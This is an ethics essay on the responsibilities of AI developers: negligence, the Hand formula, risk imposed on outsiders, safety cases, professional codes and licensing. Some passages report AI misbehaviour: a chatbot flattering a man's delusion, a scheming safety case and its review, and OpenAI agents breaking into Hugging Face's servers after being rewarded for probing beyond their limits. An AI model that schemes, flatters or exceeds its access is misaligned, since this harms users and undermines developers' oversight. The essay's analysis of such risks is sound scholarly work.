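John Forge thinks engineers should not design weapons at all. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, argued that engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm unless there is a strong assurance that people will use the results only as a just means in a just cause. By 2021 he thought that no weapons designer could have this assurance, as he explains in an exchange with Jai Galliott, who has worked on such questions for military forces (Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

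Forge starts from the principle that harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm, and he applies this to providing the means to harm as well. Building T-34 tanks in Soviet factories during the Second World War met this condition, because the army needed them to fight the German invasion. But a weapon's design can still be used after the war it was made for, and other people can copy it. Tanks of the same type helped to suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. Since a designer can't know about all such uses, Forge concludes that she can't have good reason to think they will be justified.

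Galliott replies that refusing to design weapons can also lead to deaths. An AI weapon might recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort the strike, or be programmed with the locations of schools and hospitals. If responsible designers withdraw, less reputable ones may do the work. Galliott thinks people who can make weapons safer have a duty to do so.

Much of their disagreement is about omissions. Forge doesn't think a person is to blame for failing to prevent harm. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because most of us would blame a man who smelled gas in his building and didn't bother to warn the neighbours. But a duty to prevent harm would support Galliott's position only if the safer weapon prevented more harm than it and its copies caused, and that is hard to check in advance.

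Galliott also objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn car designers, since cars kill people. Forge answers that the only purpose designers are always responsible for is an artefact's primary one, which is what they designed it to do. A lorry's primary purpose is to carry goods. If a terrorist drives one into a crowd, that use is secondary, and Forge doesn't hold the designer responsible. He thinks weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

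General-purpose AI models don't fit this scheme well. They aren't designed to kill, so Forge's prohibition doesn't cover them. But much of their misuse also differs from the terrorist's use of a lorry. The fraudster who clones a young man's voice to deceive his grandmother is using the software for what it was built to do, which is to sound like a particular person. Forge's point about copying applies more easily, because a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

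### Harm from systems that work as designed

Technology can cause harm without anyone making a mistake or committing a crime. Suppose a social network's algorithm chooses posts that will keep people reading, because longer visits sell more advertisements. Even if it does this well, it may also show people mostly opinions they already hold, making them less tolerant of people who disagree. The programmer never intended this, but we might ask whether she should have foreseen it.

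We have good reason to expect more foresight from AI experts than from other people. Forward-looking responsibility depends partly on what a person can do. A doctor who comes across a road accident has a greater duty to help than other passers-by, even though she didn't cause it. AI experts understand the technology better than the rest of us and are there when design decisions are made. Many also advise governments. Because they have more influence over the outcome, they have a greater duty to make it a good one.

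Researchers' expertise also makes it hard for others to check their excuses. If a programmer says that nobody could have predicted her system's effect on public debate, most people have to take her word for it. And if ignorance were always an excuse, experts would have a reason to stay ignorant. They should therefore have a duty to make a reasonable effort to find out what their systems might do, even when their employer hasn't asked them to.

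One programmer may see only a small part of the system, so it often makes more sense to expect foresight from the profession as a whole, whose members could combine what they know. But experts who take charge of the consequences may start deciding for everyone which consequences are good. They can reduce that danger by publishing what they find and letting the public argue about what to do.

### Responsibility without fault

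Harm sometimes comes from several actions that would each be harmless alone. Suppose one team collects millions of online conversations to train a chatbot. A second team makes the chatbot more agreeable because users prefer it that way. Another company then puts it in an app for lonely people, where it agrees with a man who believes his family is poisoning him. Let's assume that none of these actions was wrong by itself and that nobody intended the result.

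Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics usually overlooks harms that people cause together without intending them, because it concentrates on intentions. Alice and Bob may each intend something different and together cause a disaster that neither intended. Someone who looks for a guilty intention will then find nobody responsible.

Floridi begins with the people or the environment affected and asks whether they are better or worse off. He then works backwards through the network of people and programs that produced the result. By default, he holds every agent that causally contributed fully responsible, whatever it intended. He borrows partly from how neural networks learn, where an error in the output leads to corrections back through the network, and partly from strict liability, under which someone can be legally liable without being at fault. He aims more to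 prevent harm and improve how groups behave than to punish individuals.

In 2019 Wolf and colleagues adapted this idea to software. Grodzinsky and colleagues explain that Wolf's group distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the fixed history model, a developer has little responsibility for what others later do with the software. This model suits a compiler, a program that turns other programmers' code into something a computer can run. Under the chained history model, the original developer bears responsibility for later uses. This model suits a program for matching DNA samples, because such a program has one special purpose and handles sensitive data.

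AI has features of both models. It is general-purpose, like a compiler, which supports the fixed model. But it is also risky, its developers choose the training data, and they often have little control over who uses it, which support the chained model. Grodzinsky and colleagues favour the chained model for large language models, mainly because developers' choices about data can build in biases that later hurt people.

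Having less control over users makes a developer more responsible. We usually excuse people for what they couldn't control, but the developer did control the release. If it knows that it won't be able to stop strangers from misusing a model afterwards, it has more reason to be careful beforehand.

The main objection to Floridi is that blame requires foresight and the power to prevent the harm. The people whose online conversations trained the chatbot also helped cause what happened to the lonely man, and it would be absurd to blame them. But Floridi's proposal is more plausible if it isn't about blame, because someone can owe an explanation, or help repairing the damage, without having done wrong. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a similar idea from Goetze, who compares developers to parents. A parent may feel ashamed of what a grown child has done, and accountable for it, without being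 to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that this is true of some developers, but not of those who failed to look carefully for problems before release.

Causal contribution is therefore a good guide to who should answer questions and help put things right. This is useful for AI agents because responsibility for them is spread across users, model providers, deployers and others, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) observe in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. But causal contribution can't establish a moral failing, because that depends on what the person knew or should have found out.

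### Not knowing because nobody looked

Suppose a researcher builds a model that tells parents how much of a common medicine to give their children. He sincerely believes the model is safe. Nobody has tested it on questions about babies, and it sometimes answers them with the dose for an older child. A baby given that dose becomes seriously ill.

The researcher didn't know about the error, but ignorance isn't always an excuse, so it matters why nobody ran the test. Joel Feinberg, whom Heather Douglas quotes, lists several ways of being negligent. A person can judge a risk too hastily, be wilfully blind to its size, think about it conscientiously but have bad judgment, or fail to think about it at all.

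In her work on culpable ignorance, the philosopher Holly Smith distinguishes failing to find something out from later acting in ignorance of it. Here the researcher fails to test the model in spring and releases it in summer. By summer he is acting on what he honestly believes, so we might blame him only for skipping the test. In that case he is no more to blame than a colleague who skipped the same test on a model that happened to be harmless. They do seem equally careless. But the baby's parents can still demand an explanation from the researcher, and nobody can make a similar demand of his colleague.

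Gideon Rosen argues that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant, which requires an earlier failure for which he is to blame. If he committed that failure in ignorance too, the same test applies to it. He is therefore to blame only if the chain of failures began with something he did while knowing it was wrong. Because it is hard for others to tell whether it did, Rosen thinks we should be much less confident when we blame people.

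The verdict on the researcher depends on the details:

- He knew in spring that he ought to test the doses for babies, and put it off to meet the launch date. This is a knowing wrong, so even Rosen can blame him.
- He suspected that the test would find a problem and knew it was wrong to avoid it. Rosen can blame him here too.
- A colleague he had good reason to trust told him she had done the test. He has a good excuse on any of these views.
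- Testing the doses for babies never crossed his mind. On Rosen's view he isn't to blame, unless his failure to think of it goes back to some earlier knowing wrong.

The last verdict is the hardest to accept. Babies are one of the first things someone building this model should think about, and the researcher would probably have thought about them if the model had been for his own baby. His failure may show how little attention he paid to the safety of other people's children, which seems a fair reason to blame him. Rosen's defenders can rightly reply that we don't choose what comes to mind, but people who know they forget things can use a checklist. If the researcher knew he should use one and didn't bother, he knowingly did wrong.

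The lack of a test also gives him no reason to think the model is safe, so it is odd to say that he thought so because nobody had tested it. If he knows that nobody tested it, he knows he is guessing, even though he doesn't know about the error. Releasing the model is then a knowing wrong if he also realises that he shouldn't gamble with children's medicine.

A researcher might not realise that skipping safety work is wrong if all their colleagues release models first and fix problems later. Rosen's argument that blameless ignorance excuses people also covers ignorance about right and wrong, so a company's carelessness could excuse its staff. A researcher at a leading AI developer would find it hard to use this excuse in 2026, when their employer publishes reports on its safety tests and warns the public about what its models could do.

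## How much precaution does an AI developer owe to others?

A developer with a duty to look for dangers still has to decide when to stop looking. It could always test for another week, and if it waited until nobody could think of another test, it would never release anything. The best-known rule for deciding how much precaution is enough comes from an American court case about a barge.

### The Hand formula

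In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault.

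Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the injury *L* that would result, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

B < PL.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, since the person who looks after a barge shouldn't be confined to it. Crews were constantly moving barges in wartime haste, so he thought the owner should have expected some crews to be careless. An AI developer should similarly expect some customers to ignore the instructions.

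Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a developer could delay a release by two weeks to run a test, at a cost of $50 million. The test would cut the chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage from 4% to 1%. The expected damage (the loss multiplied by its probability) would fall from $80 million to $20 million. The developer would be spending $50 million to save $60 million, so skipping the test would be negligent. If the test reduced the chance only to 2%, it would save $40 million, and the developer could skip it without being negligent.

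The two weeks may not be equally useful, though. Suppose the first week costs $25 million and cuts the chance from 4% to 1.5%, which saves $50 million. The second week costs the same but only cuts the chance from 1.5% to 1%, which saves $10 million. Under the formula, the developer owes the first week but not the second, even though the whole test is worth more than it costs. To show that a developer was negligent in cutting a test short, a critic therefore has to show what the rest of the test would have achieved.

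The $50 million may also misstate the loss to society. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does. But delay can also harm customers in ways that never appear in the developer's accounts, such as by leaving doctors without a tool that helps them read X-rays for two more weeks.

Real developers rarely have figures this exact. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) argues that almost all decisions involve uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and that we treat them as known to simplify. In the example, the verdict changes if the test cuts the chance by less than 2.5 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident that precisely, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the estimate that permits release.

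### Risks to people who never agreed

The formula also ignores who gains and who loses. If a $50 million test would prevent only $40 million in expected harm, the developer may skip it, keep the money and leave strangers to bear the risk without compensation. Few people would accept a neighbour gambling with their savings because he expected to win more than they expected to lose.

Extinction raises a different problem, because it has no obvious price. If we call the loss infinite, a developer must pay any amount for even the tiniest reduction in the risk. If we instead value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the total is $80 quadrillion, even without counting people who would have been born later. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then justify a delay costing $80 billion. Whether a developer should delay now depends almost entirely on a probability that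 nobody knows how to measure.

A strict rule against putting other people at risk without their consent would protect outsiders, but it would also forbid driving, cooking and nearly everything else. A driver can't ask every pedestrian for permission, and cooking in a block of flats puts the neighbours at some risk of fire.

In *The Ethics of Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override this right. Roughly, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving could pass this test. A pedestrian is in some danger from cars, but she also takes taxis and receives deliveries, and she can vote for a lower speed limit.

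It is harder to see how the most advanced AI systems could pass this test. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help. The developer may say that the farmer will benefit from AI too, perhaps through better seeds or cheaper medicine. But hoping that benefits will reach her is a much weaker justification than ensuring that they do. She also has no influence over how much risk a company in San Francisco takes.

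Many ordinary practices may also fail Hansson's test. Car traffic may be one, since people who can't afford a car often live beside the busiest roads. If car traffic is unfair but still acceptable, an unfair distribution of risk isn't enough to show that a developer should stop. The test is more useful for working out what a developer owes to outsiders while it continues its work, such as honest information, compensation and some say in the decision.

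Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. They consider each person's complaint individually and don't add up benefits across people. They therefore reject a common defence of quick releases, that small benefits to millions of customers outweigh a grave harm to a few people.

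They disagree about whether to judge people's complaints before or after we know who gets hurt. Suppose ten million people are equally exposed to the $2 billion accident, which would take $200,000 from each of 10,000 of them. Before the accident, each of the ten million can complain only that skipping the test raises her chance of losing $200,000 by 3 in 100,000. A customer who dislikes waiting two weeks might have a complaint of about the same size. After the accident, 10,000 people have lost their savings, and each of them has a much stronger complaint than any customer who would have had to wait.

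Judging afterwards therefore supports the test, but it also seems to forbid driving, since a dead pedestrian has a much stronger complaint than a driver who would have had to walk. Judging beforehand permits driving, but it could also permit a project certain to ruin 10,000 people, as long as the exposed group is large and nobody knows who the victims will be. Both results are hard to accept, and contractualists haven't settled which way to judge.

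### Who has to show what?

The precautionary principle is a common alternative to weighing costs and benefits. Roughly, it rules out policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that what it rules out depends on how many choices we consider together. Suppose each new model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A developer considering one release might reasonably think this too small to worry about, but a hundred such releases carry a combined chance of almost 10%.

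Vredenburgh thinks we can't determine which scope to use from the principle alone, and she is pessimistic that politicians will choose the wider one. But there is a good reason to hold a developer to the wider scope. A company that plans to release a stronger model every few months has chosen the whole series, so it shouldn't be able to dismiss the series' risk by assessing each model separately.

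Some dangers also build up across companies. Vredenburgh compares these with financial crises, in which banks gradually become fragile until one shock brings many of them down. A developer that tests only its own model could miss such a danger, so regulators may need to test the wider system, as central banks do with stress tests.

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the other side was careless. This works poorly for preventing accidents, because outsiders can't test a model they have never seen. The developer can test the model, chooses when to release it, and collects the profit, so it seems fair to expect the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. That can't require proof that nothing will go wrong, since no drug company could prove that about a medicine either.

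A developer that never looked for harm can still say it has no evidence of any. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that some developers have "an obligation to know". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has undertaken to look after interests that another person can't adequately protect alone. Lange thinks a developer can become a fiduciary when people use its assistant for months, confide in it and come to rely on it. The developer controls what the assistant remembers and how it behaves, and designed it to seem to be on the user's side.

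The lonely man whose chatbot agrees that his family is poisoning him might have such conversations with it for weeks. Each one may seem harmless to him, but the developer could detect the pattern in data from many users. Lange holds that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't has already failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

This duty has limits. Fiduciary law usually requires only reasonable inquiry, and monitoring people's conversations is itself a form of power over them, as Lange acknowledges. A developer might exaggerate the cost of monitoring to avoid doing it. Lange therefore wants independent reviewers to check such claims, with access to the developer's cost estimates and the authority to publish what they find.

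Lange's argument applies to people who use an assistant over a long period, but not to a grandmother whom a fraudster phones with a cloned voice, because she has no relationship with the developer. The Hand formula, however, gives the developer a reason to investigate on her behalf too. Suppose a $1 million test has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 million of fraud, and the developer would fix any flaw it found. The test would prevent an expected $5 million of fraud, which is more than it costs, so the developer owes it to the people it would protect.

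### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely mostly on inability arguments, which are arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to do serious harm. A control argument is instead an argument that the surrounding safeguards would stop a model that had those abilities.

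Writing down the argument that a model is safe lets other people find mistakes in it. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case about scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming in a particular setting inside the company.

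The reviewers also found a logical error, which a press release saying that the model had passed its tests would not have revealed. The case treated the model as safe if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The reviewers objected that a model with only one of these could still cause severe harm, for example if somebody included the missing information in its input. The developer therefore needed to show that the model lacked both.

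A long safety case can still be worthless if it includes only favorable evidence. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes whether developers looked for evidence against their own claim. It also includes a warning about words that change meaning partway through an argument. For instance, a developer might claim that its model gives criminals no "uplift", meaning no extra ability to do harm, when its tests show only that there is no uplift in some narrower sense.

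A stricter standard would require a safety case before training continues, not only before release. The attack on Hugging Face supports this standard because it happened during a test. A developer can't test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but it could pause training at intervals, test what it has and write a case for continuing to the next stage. However, if Mills's sources are right that nobody knows how to control the newest models, nobody could honestly write a control argument for them. Requiring a safety case would then amount to requiring the developer to stop.

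### What if the risk estimates are worthless?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, argue that estimates of extinction risk aren't based on any special knowledge. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction caused by AI has no such records, and nobody has a tested theory of how it would happen. If a researcher puts the chance at 10%, her skill at building models doesn't make that number much better than anyone else's guess.

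Surveys of experts don't solve this problem. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) cites one in which 36% of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war this century. This shows that the worry is common among experts, but many people can share a guess that none of them has good evidence for.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, most duties of precaution would remain. Fraudsters already clone voices, and an untested medical model can give a baby the wrong dose. Developers have reason to test for these harms, secure a model's weights and keep their agents out of other people's computers, whether or not AI threatens extinction. They would also still owe the public honest reports of what they find.

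An argument for stopping AI development would fail if it relied only on someone's estimate of extinction risk. The duty to guard against misuse for biological weapons is an intermediate case. Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, but people know a good deal about epidemics and laboratories, and developers can test whether a model gives dangerous help.

The sceptics' argument also makes it harder to call the risk negligible, since that too would require knowledge nobody has. A sceptic can reasonably reply that people can imagine endless disasters, and we can't reorganise society around all of them. This is a good reason to reject very expensive precautions supported only by speculation, but not to skip a cheap test.

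*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses another sceptical argument, "Checkpoints for Intervention", according to which people would have several opportunities to notice a dangerous system and stop it before it could destroy humanity. If so, monitoring is more important, because a checkpoint is useful only if somebody is watching and willing to act. OpenAI's staff missed such an opportunity after the alarm of 27 June.

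Other people's scepticism also doesn't excuse developers who believe in the danger. A man who fires a gun into a crowd, thinking it is loaded, has acted terribly even if the gun turns out to be empty. An executive who thinks a release has a real chance of killing millions of people needs a justification that makes sense given what she believes, whether or not the sceptics later turn out to be right.

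### Could safety work make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that AI could destroy humanity, and argue that this is a reason against some safety work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

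1. An AI system will fail at some point. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this to everything people call safety. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous later. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe, and consider several ways to resolve it.

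An optimist may deny the first premise by arguing that safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes precise control while causing damage doesn't. Even if safety usually stays ahead, one lapse could be enough. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep a very powerful AI safe forever, but weaker reasons to think that failure is certain within the period a developer is planning for.

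Someone who rejects the second premise may propose to soften the fall by limiting the damage an AI can do. Cappelen and colleagues reply that, for a very powerful AI, this also requires near-perfect control. But they allow that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber is less likely to fall and can grab them if she does. I think this concession matters more than they suggest, because much safety work resembles the handles. Strict limits on an agent's internet access make an escape less likely and also restrict what the agent can do if another safeguard fails.

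The argument's most important assumption is that we should focus on the first failure. Suppose there is a one in two chance of an accident each year, and an accident would kill 10,000 people in year one, 20,000 in year two, and so on. On average, the first accident happens in year two and kills 20,000 people. Safety work that halves the yearly chance delays the first accident to year four on average, when it kills 40,000, so the argument works if we count only the first accident.

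But if developers carry on after an accident, we would expect 50,000 deaths in the first four years without the safety work and 25,000 with it. With the safety work, the first accident is worse on average, but fewer people die overall. The argument against safety work is therefore much stronger if development stops after the first accident.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case where a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. They agree that we should save it, even though this makes the first attack larger. But they argue that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen, and an early accident might prevent them by making people more careful. It might, but after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI paused some of its training for weeks and then resumed. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably have more effect,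 though nobody knows whether it would be enough to prevent later ones.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of safety work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who had skimmed the paper objected that the main safety measure people propose is a pause. Pausing is more like persuading the climber to come down, but other measures do resemble chalk. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial to making them reliable enough to sell. Those sales help pay for more powerful models.

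Even if all four premises were true, they would not justify skipping tests to release sooner. The reason to refuse the climber chalk is to keep him near the ground, but a developer that drops its safety work and keeps building is still climbing. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as one policy that could follow from their argument, and a company trying to release quickly would be unlikely to welcome that.

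In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using an accident as a warning to win support for banning dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also point out that the accident would have to be bad enough to frighten people but not so bad that it was too late to act. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who deliberately relaxes safety rules in the hope of an accident seems to use the victims as a mere means to help others.

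Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to their critics that they support making use of accidents that happen, but not causing them. This position, which their critics largely share, gives a developer no grounds for defending a skipped test as a public service.

It is also uncertain how much developers learn from accidents. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that when a model misbehaves, its makers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Its example is sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, which continued in August 2025 after months of bad publicity. OpenAI did investigate more thoroughly after agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing beyond their limits, though it would have been better to discover this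 before the attack.

### When nothing goes wrong

The developer in the earlier example could cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1% with a two-week test. It might skip the test and have no accident. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* describes a similar case, in which an engineer doesn't reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% risk of collapse. The bridge holds. According to a view called actualism, the engineer acted rightly because the result was good. The article objects that actualism can't guide anyone's actions, since the engineer had to decide before she knew the result.

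Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called the wider problem moral luck in the 1970s. Two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame that driver far more, although the only difference between the two is where the child happened to be. It seems unfair to judge people by something they didn't control, but it would also be strange to treat the two drivers exactly alike.

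As with the untested medical model, part of the difference between a developer whose skipped test leads to an accident and one who gets lucky is what they owe afterwards. The first owes the victims compensation, but the second also acted wrongly, because it took the same unjustified risk.

An act can wrong someone even if it does them no harm. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which she profits. She has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a decision free of that conflict of interest. Strangers aren't owed a trustee's duty, but they can also have a complaint without being injured. A patient who learned that her surgeon had been drunk during a successful operation would be right to be angry with him.

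A developer can also be unlucky. If the test would have reduced the chance only to 2%, the developer was free to skip it under the Hand formula. If it skips the test and the accident happens, it wasn't negligent by that standard, and it would be unfair to say afterward that the test had obviously been worth $50 million. But the developer took the risk for its own benefit and without the victims' agreement, so they still have a good claim to compensation.

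A developer can also draw the wrong lesson from good luck. If each of ten launches has a 4% chance of an accident, there is about a 66% chance that none of the ten will have one. A company that skipped the test every time would probably have a clean record, and its executives might sincerely conclude that the testers worried too much.

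## What do professional codes and the law require of AI researchers?

Professional codes for engineers and computer scientists have included rules about public safety for decades. A researcher at an AI developer may belong to a society that has such a code, but her job rarely depends on following it. Europe and several US states now regulate her employer, though their laws impose few duties on her personally.

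### The duties in the codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society, asks computing professionals in the preamble to its code to reflect on the wider impacts of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". Under the 2018 version of the code, its first update since 1992, members should take extraordinary care to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it in use or not release it. A developer that tests a model thoroughly, releases it and then stops monitoring it would fall short of this standard.

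The IEEE, an engineering society, and the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) both tell their members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. IEEE members must also promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. When someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the NSPE requires the engineer to notify their employer or client, and any other authority that may be appropriate. Under this rule, the testers of the bill-paying assistant, whose memo the executive read and ignored, would have had to consider telling someone outside the company.

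The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also jointly approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Under its full version, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The researcher who sincerely believed in his untested medicine model would break this rule, because his belief had no foundation.

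Members also have to be careful about raising an alarm. The older version of ACM's *Code of Ethics* required them to investigate thoroughly before reporting a violation, because "the assessment of risk and responsibility must be credible", and suggested that they ask other professionals for advice. This is sensible, since a false alarm can ruin a harmless product, but a cautious employee who sees only part of the evidence might never feel ready to report. The same version required "full disclosure of all pertinent system limitations and problems", which would forbid a developer's staff from hiding a bad test result.

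The joint code's preamble acknowledges that aspirations sound fine but need details. For AI, those details are mostly missing. None of these codes specifies how long developers must test a model or how dangerous it must be before the company is barred from releasing it.

### Who can lose a licence

The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code. But AI researchers don't have to join the ACM, and an expelled member can still train models, because that doesn't require a licence.

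Civil engineers have more to lose personally than AI researchers when they skip a safety check. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd and killed 114 people. The steel company had proposed a simpler way to hang the walkways, which doubled the load on some of the joints. The engineers approved its drawings without doing the routine calculation of whether those joints would hold. Nobody went to prison, but Missouri took away two engineers' licences and also penalised their firm.

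Doctors can lose their licences too. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield for dishonesty and for his treatment of children in the study behind his claim that a vaccine might cause autism. He could no longer practise medicine in Britain, but he continued to talk about vaccines. Doctors need a licence to treat patients, so a biologist who never treats anyone doesn't need one, however dangerous her experiments are.

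Licensing would give an AI researcher some power to resist her managers. If the law required a licensed person to approve each release, an executive who wanted to rush one couldn't just ask someone else when she refused, because the replacement would be risking a licence too. A record of misconduct would also follow a researcher from one company to the next.

The main difficulty with licensing AI researchers is deciding what to put in the exam. A structural engineer can calculate whether a joint will hold, but nobody has a comparable method for showing that a model won't deceive its makers. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 for a similar reason, calling it premature. American licensing boards still introduced a software engineering exam in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Hardly any employer required the licence, so the low turnout is better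 evidence about voluntary licensing than about compulsory licensing. A compulsory licence might shut out students and small research groups, and the largest companies would probably have the most influence over the exam.

A narrower scheme could license only the people who approve or check a release. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that governments explore licences for the independent evaluators who examine the largest developers' models. It also wants each developer to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework, which sets out how the developer evaluates and handles serious risks. Naming an officer is easy, and it would leave at least one person at the company unable to say that safety was somebody else's job. But an officer without a licence has less protection from her employer, which can replace her with someone who raises fewer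 objections.

### What the research community tried

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact". The next year the organisers moved questions about impact into a checklist that also covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation founded by technology companies, was discussing the same problem with researchers at the time. According to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), some researchers thought that downstream consequences were none of their business. Others felt responsible but didn't know what to do about it. The organisation made six recommendations:

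1. Researchers should report more about each project, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
2. They should make it normal to discuss downstream consequences.
3. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier, before a project is finished.
4. They should commend researchers who identify possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review.
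6. They should also have a separate review process for papers that may be risky.

Researchers working on video manipulation, for example, might describe a legitimate use such as swapping faces in films, discuss the danger of fake pornography, and point readers to software that detects manipulated images. The Partnership on AI doesn't expect researchers to foresee everything. It thinks they will get better at anticipating harm with practice, and that those who contribute more have a greater responsibility to consider the effects of their work.

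Earlier review is probably the most useful of the six. A statement that an author writes just before the deadline can warn readers, but by then the experiments are over and the model exists. The Partnership on AI also worries that badly run reviews could create a false sense of security. A statement about possible misuse might reassure people even though nobody has tested for it.

Conferences also have little influence over developers. A rejection from NeurIPS matters a great deal to a doctoral student, but a company can post its results on its own website and release the model the same day. The Partnership on AI focused its recommendations on publication and largely left out the step from research to product.

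Education is a slower approach. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, learned as an undergraduate to calculate the minimum radius of a nuclear bomb, and found it strange that nobody discussed what such knowledge could do. In 2015 he ended a lecture with nine minutes of advice to students about to meet employers at a careers fair. Some told him that no one in the faculty had seriously discussed ethics with them before. The course that followed is now a book-length set of notes, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), which uses cases such as the 2008 financial crisis and the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

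Chiodo considers a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians necessary but not sufficient. He also offers a ten-part guide to working responsibly, which begins with deciding whether to start a project and ends with planning for emergencies. But unlike a medical student, a mathematician at Cambridge can graduate without any ethics training, because the ethics course is voluntary, has no exam and isn't an official part of any degree.

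### The pause that held

Molecular biologists once restrained their own research. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some of them worried about what might escape. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, including those that might give bacteria new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers largely complied.

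About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The group deferred a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

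The agreement lasted partly because the delay was short and most researchers could then go back to work. Funding soon helped to enforce it too. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and most American researchers in the field depended on its grants. When Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed, he lost grants. As evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared, the authorities relaxed the rules.

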